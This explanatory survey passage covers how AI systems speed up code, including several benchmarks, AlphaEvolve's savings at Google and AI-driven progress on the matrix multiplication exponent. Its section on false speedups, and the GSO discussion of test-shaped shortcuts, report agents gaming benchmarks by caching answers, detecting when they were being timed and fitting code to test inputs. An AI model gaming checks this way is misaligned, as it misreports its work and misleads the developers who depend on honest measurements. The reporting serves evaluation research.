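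Some earlier systems learned from examples instead. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (2023) introduced PIE, a dataset of edits that people had made to speed up their own C++ programs for programming contests. Each edit provided a slower and a faster version of a program, and a model could be trained on these pairs. Running times on real machines varied too much to show which version was faster, so the paper timed every program in gem5, a processor simulator that gives a deterministic program the same time on every run.

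### AlgoTune

*AlgoTune* (Press, Amos and colleagues, 2025) asks language models to write faster solvers than those in widely used scientific software. The version presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference has 120 tasks from computer science, physics and mathematics, contributed by experts in those fields. Each task has a reference solver, often from a library such as SciPy (scientific computing), scikit-learn (machine learning) or CVXPY (convex optimization). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, describes a later version with 154 tasks, including gzip compression, AES encryption and the singular value decomposition of a matrix.

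A model's score is the harmonic mean of its speedups, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/speedup. For speedups of 1, 1 and 10, the harmonic mean is 3/2.1, or 1.43, while the ordinary average is 4. A score of 1 means no improvement over the reference solvers.

AlgoTuner, an agent that Press and colleagues built, reached an average speedup of 1.58×. They concluded that the models failed to discover new algorithms and tended to make "surface-level optimizations". These keep the same algorithm but make its steps faster, for instance by compiling a Python loop.

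More recent models have done somewhat better. *SEDIMA* (Abaskohi, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) tested five models on the 154-task version, allowing 100 attempts per run. The harmonic means ranged from 1.44 for Qwen 3 Coder to 1.94 for Gemini 3 Pro, which had access to a memory of lessons from other tasks. These research runs used a different agent, so their results aren't directly comparable with the 1.58 or with leaderboard entries. Stronger models were available when the results appeared in October 2026.

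The score of 1.94 summarizes widely varying results. In the table of per-task results, Gemini 3 Pro's best run achieved a speedup of 10% or less on about 40 of the 154 tasks and at least tenfold on 31. The median speedup was about 2.3 and the ordinary average about 15. The largest was 320-fold, on a linear program for planning under uncertainty.

Another large speedup, 204-fold, came on water filling, the task of dividing a fixed amount of power among communication channels. A general optimizer such as CVXPY can solve it with the same iterative method it uses for thousands of other problems, but a textbook method sorts the channels by quality and then computes the answer almost directly. Many AlgoTune tasks can be sped up with a specialized method like this, because a general library can't include the best method for every special case.

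Nothing in the runs of 2026 models suggests that a model found an algorithm new to the field, so there is still no sign of a frontier-relative gain. The preference for surface-level changes found in 2025 looks weaker, since hundredfold speedups over compiled library code are hard to explain by tuning alone. However, neither Press and colleagues' summary nor Abaskohi and colleagues' tables give the share of solutions that lowered a growth rate, and a large speedup at one input size doesn't prove that any did.

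It can be hard to judge whether a model has changed the algorithm, as one solution described by Abaskohi and colleagues shows. The task is to choose which facilities to open, and which customers each should serve, at the lowest total cost. An early version of the program used a general solver called CBC and was 2.36 times faster than the reference. The model then switched to CP-SAT, a solver designed for problems made up mostly of yes-or-no decisions, and the speedup rose to 3.99 times.

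The model changed the algorithm here, but both solvers can take exponential time on hard cases, and a single timing can't show whether one's running time grows more slowly. The new program also stops after 30 seconds and accepts an answer it hasn't proved optimal, while the old one always finished the proof. Abaskohi and colleagues point out that this difference may account for part of the speedup.

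In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture in 121 runs of such search loops. The most common edit adjusted numerical settings, but changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score.

### A library call replaced by a better algorithm

Two-dimensional convolution, which programs use to blur images, shows how a known algorithm can give an asymptotic speedup over the program being optimized. Convolution slides a grid of weights across an image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, and adds up the products at every position. SciPy's `convolve2d` computes it this way, which takes N²·M² multiplications for an image of N × N pixels and a grid of M × M weights.

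The alternative is to apply the fast Fourier transform to the image and the weights, multiply the two results point by point, and transform the product back. This gives the same answer, apart from small rounding errors. The program must pad both grids to L × L points, where L = N + M − 1, and each of the three transforms takes about L²·log₂(L²) steps.

| Image | Weights | Direct method: multiplications | Fourier method: steps | Ratio |
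|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 25 × 25 | 6.25 million | 0.66 million | 10 |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 250 × 250 | 62.5 billion | 98 million | 640 |
| 10,000 × 10,000 | 2,500 × 2,500 | 625 trillion | 13 billion | 48,000 |

If the grid of weights grows with the image, the direct method takes time proportional to N⁴ and the Fourier method takes time proportional to N²·log N. A Fourier step takes longer than a multiplication, so the measured speedups would be smaller than the ratio of these two expressions. If the grid of weights stays at 3 × 3, the direct method is usually the better choice.

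On AlgoTune's task `convolve2d_full_fill`, the five models' programs ran 46 to 185 times faster than the reference. Abaskohi and colleagues don't print the code, but the result on a related task suggests that the models used the Fourier method. Every model scored exactly 1.00 on `fft_convolution`, where the reference solver, judging by the task's name, already uses the Fourier transform.

This speedup did not require a new algorithm, because the fast Fourier transform has been standard since the 1960s and SciPy's `fftconvolve` function already applies it to convolution. The reference solver called a much slower function from the same library. A model that makes this switch achieves the same kind of improvement as a database planner that replaces a nested loop with a hash join, but nobody had to program the choice in advance.

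### Whole repositories

An AlgoTune task gives the model a single function to speed up. Speeding up a large codebase first requires finding the slow part, and four benchmarks test this using real improvements made by developers.

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) collects 102 speedups that developers made in ten codebases. An agent (a model with access to files and a command line) receives the old code and a slow test, and succeeds if its version is correct and reaches at least 95% of the developer's speed. The best model at the time, Claude 4.0, succeeded on fewer than 5% of tasks. The success rates of two other models rose to about 15% when they had ten attempts per task.

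Lack of ideas was only part of the problem. When Shetty and colleagues gave the model o4-mini a description of the expert's plan, it still succeeded on the first attempt only 5.7% of the time. With ten attempts, it solved 21% of the tasks in which the developer had changed only Python code, but just 4% of those that involved languages such as C.

In nearly 30% of its attempts, o4-mini made what Shetty and colleagues call lazy optimizations. Some agents added a compiler setting to a project that already used optimized builds, or a shortcut that worked only for inputs shaped like those in the test. In one case, however, o4-mini outdid the human expert, who had only added a simple check. It rewrote the code that opens a type of image file to read only the metadata it needed instead of decompressing whole frames, which reduced the running time from O(n²) to O(n). Shetty and colleagues don't count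 how many other successful edits improved the asymptotic running time.

*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 498 tasks from nine Python libraries. The score is the harmonic mean of the agent's speedup divided by the expert's, so 1 means the agent matched the experts. Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest, at 0.225. The agents did well where the expert's gain was small and badly where it was large. More than 68% of the experts' total gain came from functions the agents never edited.

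The agents also tended to add a shortcut where an expert would remove the slow step. One task involved comparing columns of data in the pandas library. The expert stopped the code from converting every value to a slow general-purpose format, which made it 20.5 times faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided the conversion only for columns with no missing values, and its version was 2.3 times faster on the test. Both versions still have to go through the whole column, so even the expert's speedup is a constant factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged.

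Ma and colleagues used a model to sort the experts' edits by type. One type, algorithms and data structures, includes edits that lower the growth rate, but also edits that remove redundant passes over the data, which may save only a constant factor. They used the classification to show how varied the tasks were, and applied it only to the experts' edits.

*SWE-Perf* (2025) has 140 tasks and, according to Ma and colleagues, tells the agent which functions to optimize. It measures speed with the repository's own correctness tests. Developers keep such tests short so they can run them often. The inputs are therefore usually small, and an asymptotically faster algorithm makes little difference on small inputs.

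The fourth benchmark, *FormulaCode* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2025), contains 451 slow spots from six Python packages and uses performance tests that the packages' developers maintain. In one example, from the astronomy package Astropy, creating an angle was up to 14 times slower than creating comparable objects. The developers made it two to five times faster, again a constant-factor gain, by skipping checks on values already known to be valid and by using faster comparisons. An expanded version, *FormulaCode* (2026), found that agents are better at improving single functions than at optimizing across a repository.

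None of the four benchmarks appears to report what share of successful edits lowered a growth rate, but two other studies compare optimization strategies. In *Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?* (2025), model-written patches had the highest median improvement when they used the developer's strategy, and patches that used a different one rarely gained much. *Pattern-Driven Evaluation of LLM Code Optimization* (2026) tested models on improvements that compilers can't make. Replacing an algorithm was among the hardest, even for strong models with extra guidance, because it often meant changing many parts of a program together while preserving conditions the original code never stated.

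Agents already optimize code outside benchmarks. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 performance improvements proposed by agents with 1,130 proposed by people, all submitted to open-source projects up to June 2026. The two groups used similar strategies, but maintainers accepted 54.4% of the agents' proposals and 73.3% of the people's. Among proposals with some supporting evidence, only about half in each group reported a performance measurement.

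The agents relied less on benchmarks and more on reasoning about the code. Reasoning can be better evidence of a growth rate because it applies to every input size, but it can't establish that people's actual inputs are above the crossover size.

### GPU kernels

A kernel is a program that runs on a graphics processor and carries out an operation such as multiplying two matrices. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) asked models to write kernels for 250 workloads from the machine-learning library PyTorch. Its measure, fast_p, is the percentage of kernels that are correct and more than p times as fast as the baseline, so fast_2 is the percentage that are correct and more than twice as fast.

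As with tensor superoptimizers, most of the possible improvement comes from moving less data, which gives constant-factor speedups. An asymptotic speedup is possible if the workload multiplies matrices in a wasteful order, but fast_p would count a kernel that fixes the order the same as any other kernel above the speedup threshold.

*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) re-examined the results with stricter checks. Models rarely beat PyTorch's automatic compiler on operations limited by arithmetic. On operations limited by memory traffic, they could combine steps to beat PyTorch running without the compiler, but that is a low standard because the compiler is freely available. According to the paper, several groups had independently found weaknesses in KernelBench's correctness tests, and many published results would probably change under stricter ones.

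### What an average hides

The choice of average can change a result several-fold. Gemini 3 Pro's figures for the same run are 1.94, 2.3 and 15, depending on the average used. Benchmark designers avoid the arithmetic mean because a few huge speedups dominate it. The geometric mean has a similar weakness. Shetty and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower. The geometric mean of the two results is a tenfold speedup, while the harmonic mean is 0.2, a fivefold slowdown.

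The harmonic mean gives little more credit for a very large speedup than for a moderate one, which is a drawback for anyone interested in growth rates. If Gemini 3 Pro had improved one AlgoTune task by a factor of a million instead of ten, its score would have risen from 1.940 to 1.942. If a quarter of the tasks allow no improvement, no model can score above 4, however fast it makes the others. A model could therefore find algorithms with better growth rates for dozens of tasks and still get a score that looks like the result of modest tuning.

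In SWE-fficiency the same average has the opposite effect, because the score divides each speedup by the expert's. Missing one improvement that the expert found can outweigh many successes. The lowest possible score on a task is 0.001, so an agent that matched the expert on 99 tasks and got 0.001 on one would average 100/1,099, or about 0.09. This explains how GPT-5.2 could beat the expert on 52% of tasks and still score only 0.148 overall. The largest expert speedup in the collection was about 249,000-fold, and an agent that left that program as slow as before would get the minimum score.

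### Weak baselines and false speedups

An untuned reference solver makes every gain look larger. AlgoTune's references come from respected libraries, but a general solver may spend most of its time on preparation that a special-purpose program can skip. Suppose the reference takes 5 milliseconds to set up a problem and then 1 microsecond per item, while the model's version skips the setup but takes the same time per item. The new program is 101 times faster with 50 items, but only 1.05 times faster with 100,000. The growth rate hasn't changed, so the speedup nearly disappears on large inputs, where speed matters most.

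Models can also produce fake speedups. While Ma and colleagues were developing their benchmark, some agents wrote code that saved its answer during the first timed run and returned it in later ones. Others examined the chain of function calls to detect whether the benchmark was timing them. Ma and colleagues added checks against both.

Some agents also fitted their code to the test workload. One patch changed a pandas function that applies a calculation to groups of rows so that it returned the data unchanged. Another patch replaced a basic NumPy function for the whole program. It passed the timing test but broke other code that called the function. More thorough correctness tests catch many of these patches, but the tests have to cover inputs that the agent hasn't seen.

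A stored answer can look like an asymptotic speedup. Looking it up takes about the same time regardless of the original problem's size, so an evaluator that reused its inputs would measure a constant running time.

### Testing for a growth rate

The most basic obstacle to answering this question is that these benchmarks usually time each program at fixed input sizes. One SWE-fficiency task stacks 10,000 arrays in the library Dask and then selects each in turn. If each selection takes time proportional to the number of arrays, the whole workload takes quadratic time. One patch might make each selection ten times faster, while another might make the selection time independent of the number of arrays. Because the workload has only one size, the speedups wouldn't show which patch had lowered the growth rate.

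Repeating the measurement at larger input sizes would usually show whether the growth rate had changed. When the input doubles, a linear program takes about twice as long and a quadratic one about four times as long. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) includes a framework that runs programs to infer their growth rates in roughly this way, and applies it to 1,190,250 solutions to 3,105 contest problems. The benchmark then asks models to write a correct solution to a given problem with a specified growth rate for time or memory.

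The best models scored up to 6.5% and 5.6% on these tasks. A model gets credit for a problem only if it meets every growth rate requested, including the inferior ones, so a model that always wrote the fastest algorithm would fail whenever the test also asked for a slower one. The low scores therefore show that the models of 2025 had little control over growth rates, but not that they were unable to find a good one. The leading models in the test were also open ones such as Qwen3 32B, well behind the best systems of late 2026.

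Applying the same framework to the programs that models wrote for AlgoTune would give the missing figure, the share of successful solutions with a lower growth rate than the reference. It would work best where the growth rates differ greatly, as with convolution. Linear and n log n programs are much harder to tell apart. When the input doubles from one million items to two million, a linear program takes 2 times as long and an n log n program takes 2.1 times as long, a difference that ordinary timing noise can hide.

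## How much have AI optimizers saved in building and running AI?

A speedup in a production system is easier to interpret than a benchmark score because the baseline is code that a company already depends on and has often tuned for years. The best-documented production savings come from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving code with language models and automatic evaluators.

### How AlphaEvolve works

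An engineer gives AlphaEvolve a complete but possibly very crude program, marks the parts it may change, and writes a function that scores any version. AlphaEvolve then runs the usual loop of model-written changes and automatic tests, but it draws on a database of earlier attempts. Each prompt contains one program from the database, along with a few other attempts and their scores. The model responds with edits, each pairing a passage of existing code with its replacement. The evaluator runs the edited program on small, easy tests first, and continues to harder ones only if the results are promising. The new program and its scores then go into the database.

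A search that keeps only the fastest program so far can get stuck, because a better design may be slower until it is complete. AlphaEvolve's database therefore also keeps programs that differ from the current best. When Google DeepMind instead gave the models the same starting program every time, it got worse results on two mathematical search problems for the same amount of computing.

FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, improved single functions of 10 to 20 lines and used millions of model outputs. AlphaEvolve can work on hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of outputs, so it can use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate each one.

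### A faster kernel for training Gemini

One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel that multiplies matrices when Google trains its Gemini models. A chip's fast memory can't hold two large matrices, so the kernel divides them into tiles and multiplies the tiles in pairs. For n-by-n matrices and square tiles with b rows, it fetches about 2n³/b numbers from slower memory. With n = 4,096, doubling b from 128 to 256 would cut this from 1.07 billion numbers to 0.54 billion, while the number of multiplications would stay at 69 billion. But larger tiles take up memory that other steps need, so the best size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices.

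AlphaEvolve searched for a better heuristic than the one Google's experts had written to choose tile sizes for a kernel used in training Gemini. Google DeepMind collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, had AlphaEvolve minimize the running time on half of them, and tested the result on the other half. The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' version did and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days instead of the months engineers would have needed.

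This is a constant-factor speedup, the only kind the setup allowed. AlphaEvolve could change only the tile sizes. This restriction kept the kernel's answers correct but also fixed the number of multiplications. Since the chip's fast memory limits b, the gain from better tiles can't keep growing with n. AlphaEvolve also found new algorithms for multiplying small matrices, but the 23% speedup doesn't come from them.

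### Amdahl's law

The two figures for Gemini differ because the kernel accounts for only part of the training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times faster takes 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of its former time, so it saves 18.7%. If that saving equals 1% of all training time, the kernel must have taken up 1/18.7 of the total, or about 5.3%. (If "23% faster" means that the kernel takes 23% less time, its share was 4.3%.)

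Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, describes this relationship. If one part of a program takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole program becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With f = 5.3%, even a kernel that took no time at all would save little:

| Speedup of the kernel | Training time saved |
|---|---|
| 1.23× | 1.0% |
| 2× | 2.7% |
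| 10× | 4.8% |
| Unlimited | 5.3% |

The same limit applies to asymptotic speedups, but f can change with the size of the input. In a standard language model, the time for attention grows with the square of the text's length, while the time for most other steps grows in proportion to the length. If attention takes 10% of the time for a text of 4,000 tokens, it would take 53% at 40,000 and 92% at 400,000. Eliminating it would make the model 1.1, 2.1 and 12 times faster, respectively. An asymptotic speedup is therefore most valuable in the part of a program whose running time grows fastest.

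### Other savings from AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel. It edited the intermediate code that Google's compiler had produced, and already heavily optimized, for one model running on GPUs. The kernel became 32% faster ("up to" 32.5%, according to Google DeepMind's announcement), and the steps before and after it became 15% faster. The speedup is almost certainly a constant factor, because changes to code at this level mostly affect when a program accesses memory and the order of its calculations. The kernel's share of the model's total running time isn't public, so the overall saving can't be calculated with Amdahl's law.

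In Google's data centers, the saving came from better decisions instead of faster code. A program called Borg assigns jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are idle, no further job can use those processors. AlphaEvolve found a new formula for ranking the machines that have room for a job. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. The machine's score is

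−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the formula favours machines where the job would use similar fractions of the free cores and free memory. If a job needs 4 cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, a machine with 8 cores and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, while one with 5 cores and 40 gigabytes free scores −5.25. The job would leave the second machine with 32 gigabytes of free memory but only one free core to use it.

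The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity compared with the heuristic the company used before. This acts like a constant-factor speedup because the same machines can do a fixed percentage more work, although no individual program runs faster.

AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU chips, which train and run AI models. However, design tools used later in the process independently found the same improvement, so AlphaEvolve's change may not have improved the finished chip.

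In May 2026 Google DeepMind published a report on AlphaEvolve's impact. Google now regularly uses the system in designing TPUs. AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what to discard from a full cache, a task that had previously taken people months. It also reduced the data written to storage per request in Google's Spanner database by 20%.

Outside Google, the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, trained and ran its models of the forces between atoms about four times faster. The report doesn't describe how well tuned either company's original code was. None of its entries mentions a lower asymptotic growth rate.

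### Load balancing with OpenEvolve

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to load balancing in mixture-of-experts models. These language models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Some experts receive more tokens than others, so the GPUs that hold them are overloaded while other GPUs wait. A load balancer copies the heavily used experts and redistributes all the experts across the GPUs whenever demand shifts.

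The paper compared OpenEvolve's program with two existing ones, an open-source balancer from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and a private one from an unnamed frontier lab. A follow-up, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, repeated the experiment with newer models. All three programs balanced the load about equally well in each paper, but their running times differed greatly:

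| Program | First paper | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's open-source balancer | 540 ms | 693 ms |
| Frontier lab's private balancer | 19.6 ms | 19.5 ms |
| AI-written balancer | 3.7 ms | 1.51 ms |

In the first paper, the AI-written balancer was 146 times faster than DeepSeek's but only about five times faster than the private one, though the paper's summary of results lists a twofold speedup over the private version. In the follow-up, the speedups were 459 times over DeepSeek's balancer and 13 times over the private one. The follow-up's case study attributes the thirteenfold gain to another search system, ShinkaEvolve, but its introduction attributes it to OpenEvolve.

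The thirteenfold speedup may also be larger than a typical run produces. The follow-up ran three search systems with two models each, three times per combination. The average scores, which combine speed and balance, ranged from 0.118 to 0.134, and the best human program scored 0.127.

DeepSeek's balancer sorts the experts by load and then, for each expert, searches the GPUs for the least loaded one with room. With E experts and G GPUs, this takes up to E·G checks. The AI-written balancer also sorts the experts, but then assigns them in a zigzag, from the first GPU to the last and back again, which takes one step per expert. If there are four GPUs and eight experts with loads of 80, 70, 60 and so on down to 10, the zigzag pairs 80 with 10, 70 with 20 and so on, so every GPU gets a total of 90.

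If the number of GPUs grows in proportion to the number of experts, E, the zigzag makes this placement step's running time grow as E·log E instead of E², an asymptotic gain over DeepSeek's program. At present sizes, though, much of the speedup comes from replacing slow Python loops with operations on whole arrays.

The private balancer already used both the zigzag and array operations, so the fivefold gain over it is probably a constant factor. Cheng and colleagues point out that the models were very unlikely to have seen the private code, and conclude that OpenEvolve rediscovered the zigzag independently. But the zigzag is a familiar pattern, which sports leagues use when teams take turns choosing players.

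The search also shows why it helps to keep other programs besides the current best one. The first versions with a zigzag pattern sometimes balanced the load worse, and the large improvement came only after OpenEvolve used the pattern in several stages of the program.

The saving from a faster balancer depends on how often it runs. If a system paused to rebalance after every ten seconds of work, replacing DeepSeek's balancer with the private one would save about 5% of the total time, and replacing the private one with OpenEvolve's would save another 0.16%. In *Automating Algorithm Discovery*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues planned to add the new balancer to vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models. Users who still had the slow version would benefit most.

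Another of the first paper's experiments used OpenEvolve to order database transactions so that they conflict as little as possible. The best published method takes linear time. When Cheng and colleagues dropped the requirement for linear time, OpenEvolve wrote a quadratic method whose schedules took 34% less time to execute. The evaluator scored only the schedules, so a method with a lower growth rate got no credit for it.

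### Token generation at OpenAI

OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a "speculator", and that the resulting improvements increased token-generation efficiency by more than 15%. The report comes from the company's post on GPT-5.6, as quoted in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a 2026 survey of AI's effect on the rate of discoveries. The quoted passage doesn't state the baseline, which was presumably OpenAI's own system before the change. If efficiency means tokens per unit of computing, each token now takes at least 13% less computing.

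A speculator is a small, fast model that guesses the next few tokens. The large model checks all the guesses in one pass, which takes little longer than generating a single token. It keeps the guesses before the first wrong one and adds one token of its own. If the speculator guesses four tokens at a time and each guess has a 70% chance of being right, a pass produces 2.77 tokens on average. Raising the chance to 77.5% increases this to 3.20, a gain of 15%.

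Even a perfect speculator would produce only five tokens per pass in this example, so better guesses give a constant-factor speedup. OpenAI's figure covers all of token generation, so it is closer to a total saving than AlphaEvolve's figures for single kernels.

### Why speedups on test code are so much larger

AI companies also test how well new models can speed up training code, and the speedups in these tests are much larger. According to the blog Data Science Dojo, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a task in which the model optimizes the training of a smaller AI model, and Mythos 5 achieved a 69.61× speedup. This speedup is relative to the task's starting code, and a single ratio can't show whether the growth rate of the running time changed.

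The result is weak evidence of how much Mythos 5 could speed up Anthropic's own training, because the size of a speedup depends on how slow the starting code is. Suppose the starting code takes 70 minutes and the best possible version takes one. A model that finds the best version gets a 70-fold speedup, but if experts had already reduced the time to 1.2 minutes, the same program would be only a 1.2× speedup. In a real case, the same load balancer was 146 times faster than one baseline and five times faster than another. Speedups also tend to be smaller in public contests, where new entries are compared with the previous record. When the company Hiverge used AI to set a record for training a small image classifier, it reduced the previous best time by about 23%.

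Small training tasks may also have different bottlenecks from large ones. Loading data or running slow Python code can take up much of a small model's training time. A run on thousands of chips also spends time passing data between them, which a faster program for one chip doesn't reduce.

Large speedups over untuned code can still be useful. Researchers write many experimental programs that they run only a few times, so paying an expert to tune each one would cost more than it saved. OpenEvolve's search for a better load balancer took five hours and cost less than $10. At that price, tuning is worthwhile for much more code. The total saving depends on how much of a company's computing goes to such programs, which outsiders don't know. *How much has discovery accelerated?* notes that AI labs may be finding more efficient algorithms without disclosing them.

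## How did AI bring down the exponent of matrix multiplication?

The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the answer, or n³ in total. The matrix multiplication exponent, written ω (omega), is roughly the lowest power of n that any algorithm can achieve. Formally, it is the smallest number such that, for every γ > 0, some algorithm needs only O(n^(ω+γ)) arithmetic operations. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries. Between 1969 and 2025, people lowered the best known upper bound on ω from 3 to 2.371339. In the autumn of 2026, an OpenAI model lowered the bound to 9/4 and then proved that it can't go lower.

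### Seven multiplications instead of eight

The ordinary method multiplies two 2-by-2 matrices with eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. If the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h), the seven products are:

```
m1 = (a + d)(e + h)      m5 = (a + b)h
m2 = (c + d)e            m6 = (c - a)(e + f)
m3 = a(f - h)            m7 = (b - d)(g + h)
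m4 = d(g - e)

top left     = m1 + m4 - m5 + m7     top right    = m3 + m5
bottom left  = m2 + m4               bottom right = m1 - m2 + m3 + m6
```

For example, m3 + m5 is af − ah + ah + bh, which leaves af + bh, the correct top right entry.

The formulas never swap the two factors of a product, so they still work if a to h are themselves matrices. To multiply matrices with 1,024 rows, a program can split each into four blocks of 512 rows, apply the formulas, and compute each of the seven block products in the same way. After ten halvings, the blocks are single numbers, and the program has used 7¹⁰ (282 million) multiplications instead of 8¹⁰ (1.07 billion). For n = 2^k, the count is 7^k, which equals n^(log₂7), or about n^2.807. *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Chan, 2020) derives ω < 2.808 this way.

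Saving one multiplication in eight just once would give a constant-factor speedup of 1.14. Recursion repeats the saving at every level, and the number of levels grows with n. The ordinary method uses 3.8 times as many multiplications as Strassen's for matrices with 1,024 rows, and 14.4 times as many for matrices with about a million. Strassen's formulas need 18 additions where the ordinary method needs four, but adding two blocks takes time proportional to their number of entries, so the extra additions affect only the constant factor.

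A method that multiplies v-by-v matrices with r multiplications gives an exponent of log_v r if it also works on blocks. Searching small cases can therefore produce an asymptotic speedup, and a computer can check each candidate with simple algebra.

### AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve on 4-by-4 matrices

Strassen's formulas, applied twice, multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In 2022 Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor turned the search for a method with fewer multiplications into a game. The board was a 16 × 16 × 16 table recording which products of entries belong in which entry of the answer. Each move subtracted the pattern that one multiplication produces, and the goal was to reduce the table to zeros in as few moves as possible.

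AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, which gives an exponent of log₄47, or about 2.777. However, its method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0 and any unwanted term that appears twice cancels. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a method for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers that uses 48 multiplications, for an exponent of about 2.792. Google DeepMind presented this as an improvement on Strassen's algorithm in that setting, in an announcement quoted in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) of a forum for users of the proof language Lean.

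AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve both did better than Strassen's recursion on 4-by-4 matrices, but neither came near the record exponent. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lists the bounds on the exponent since 1969. The record was about 2.37286 when AlphaTensor appeared and 2.371339 when AlphaEvolve did. AlphaEvolve's exponent of 2.792 would have been a record in 1978, when Victor Pan reached 2.796, but not in 1979, when four Italian mathematicians reached 2.7799.

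No 4-by-4 method of this kind could have set a record for the exponent in 2025. It would have had to use 26 multiplications or fewer, but Markus Bläser proved in 1999 that multiplying n-by-n matrices takes at least 2.5n² − 3n, which is 28 for n = 4. Record exponents come from constructions that become useful only for enormous matrices.

### The August 2026 record

Those constructions use the laser method, which has produced every improvement of the past 40 years, according to *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026). The method starts from a calculation that takes little computation but isn't a matrix multiplication. It combines many copies of that calculation and sets some of the inputs to zero, so that what remains splits into many separate matrix products. The more products remain, and the larger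 they are, the lower the exponent.

Deciding which parts to keep is an optimization problem. In 2025 Josh Alman and colleagues proved that any choice that satisfies certain constraints gives a valid upper bound on ω, even if it is not the best choice. An optimizer can therefore use any search method, because a separate calculation can confirm the bound afterwards.

The problem has a setting called the maximum recursion level. Higher levels can give better bounds, but the difficulty grows doubly exponentially with the level. Alman and colleagues had used level 3, which has about 25,000 adjustable numbers. Dupont and colleagues reformulated the problem to run in parallel on machine-learning hardware and solved level 4, which has about 7 million. They adjusted the numbers by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. This lowered the bound on the exponent by 0.97 × 10⁻⁴.

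They then had AlphaEvolve improve the optimization program, which lowered the bound on the exponent by a further 0.65 × 10⁻⁴, to ω < 2.371177. About 40% of the gain therefore came from AlphaEvolve, and the rest came from a method that people had designed. People also supplied the theorem and the optimization problem, and Alman, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Renfei Zhou worked on both the 2025 theorem and the new paper.

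On 6 October Zadeh lowered the laser method's bound on the exponent to 2.371159. Zadeh's search made many parts of the construction share the same values, so it had only 212,820 numbers to adjust. The program that checks the result needs only Python's standard library. The laser method's bound was no longer the record by then, because OpenAI had posted bounds of 2.258 on 24 September and 9/4 on 2 October.

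### Three products for the price of one

OpenAI's proof, which one of the company's unreleased models produced, starts from polynomials. A program can multiply two polynomials with 100 coefficients each using 199 multiplications of varying numbers, rather than the 100 × 100 needed to multiply every pair of coefficients. The product has only 199 coefficients, and its values at 199 points are enough to work them out. So the program evaluates both polynomials at 199 points, multiplies the two values at each point, and reconstructs the product from the results. The other steps use only additions and multiplications by constants, which don't affect the exponent.

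Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, builds on a trick from OpenAI's proof that computes three products at once. Suppose a program has to multiply one polynomial A, with 100 coefficients, by three others. P and R also have 100 coefficients, and Q has 199. Place them one after another in a single polynomial with 399 coefficients, and multiply Q by a tiny number ε:

P + ε·z¹⁰⁰·Q + z²⁹⁹·R

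Multiplying this by A puts the product A·P in positions 0 to 198 of the result and A·R in positions 299 to 497. The 100 positions between them contain only ε times the middle coefficients of A·Q, so dividing by ε recovers those coefficients exactly. Elsewhere A·Q overlaps the other two products, but the resulting errors approach zero as ε does. A standard technique due to Dario Bini then removes ε by combining the results for several values of ε, without affecting the exponent.

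The combined multiplication takes 498 steps, one for each coefficient of the result. Three separate multiplications would take 199 each, or 597 in total. Computing the middle 100 coefficients of A·Q also takes 199 steps, by a standard duality. As with Strassen's formulas, a modest reduction in the steps of one fixed calculation becomes an asymptotic speedup when an algorithm repeats it.

### From polynomials to 9/4

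*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) gives a short version of the rest of the argument. It assigns each calculation a value, roughly the amount of matrix multiplication one can extract from it. Multiplying an a-by-b matrix by a b-by-c matrix has value a·b·c. Let ν(p, q) be the value of multiplying a polynomial with p coefficients by one with q.

1. By the three-for-one trick, lengthening the second polynomial from q to 3q + p − 1 coefficients at least triples the value. The 2q + p − 1 new coefficients together add at least 2·ν(p, q).
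2. Each new coefficient adds no more value than the one before it, so the first adds at least 2·ν(p, q)/(2q + p − 1). When p = q, making the second polynomial 1% longer therefore raises the value by at least about two thirds of 1%.
3. The same is true of the first polynomial. Making both 1% longer raises the value by about four thirds of 1% or more, so ν(p, p) is at least p^(4/3).
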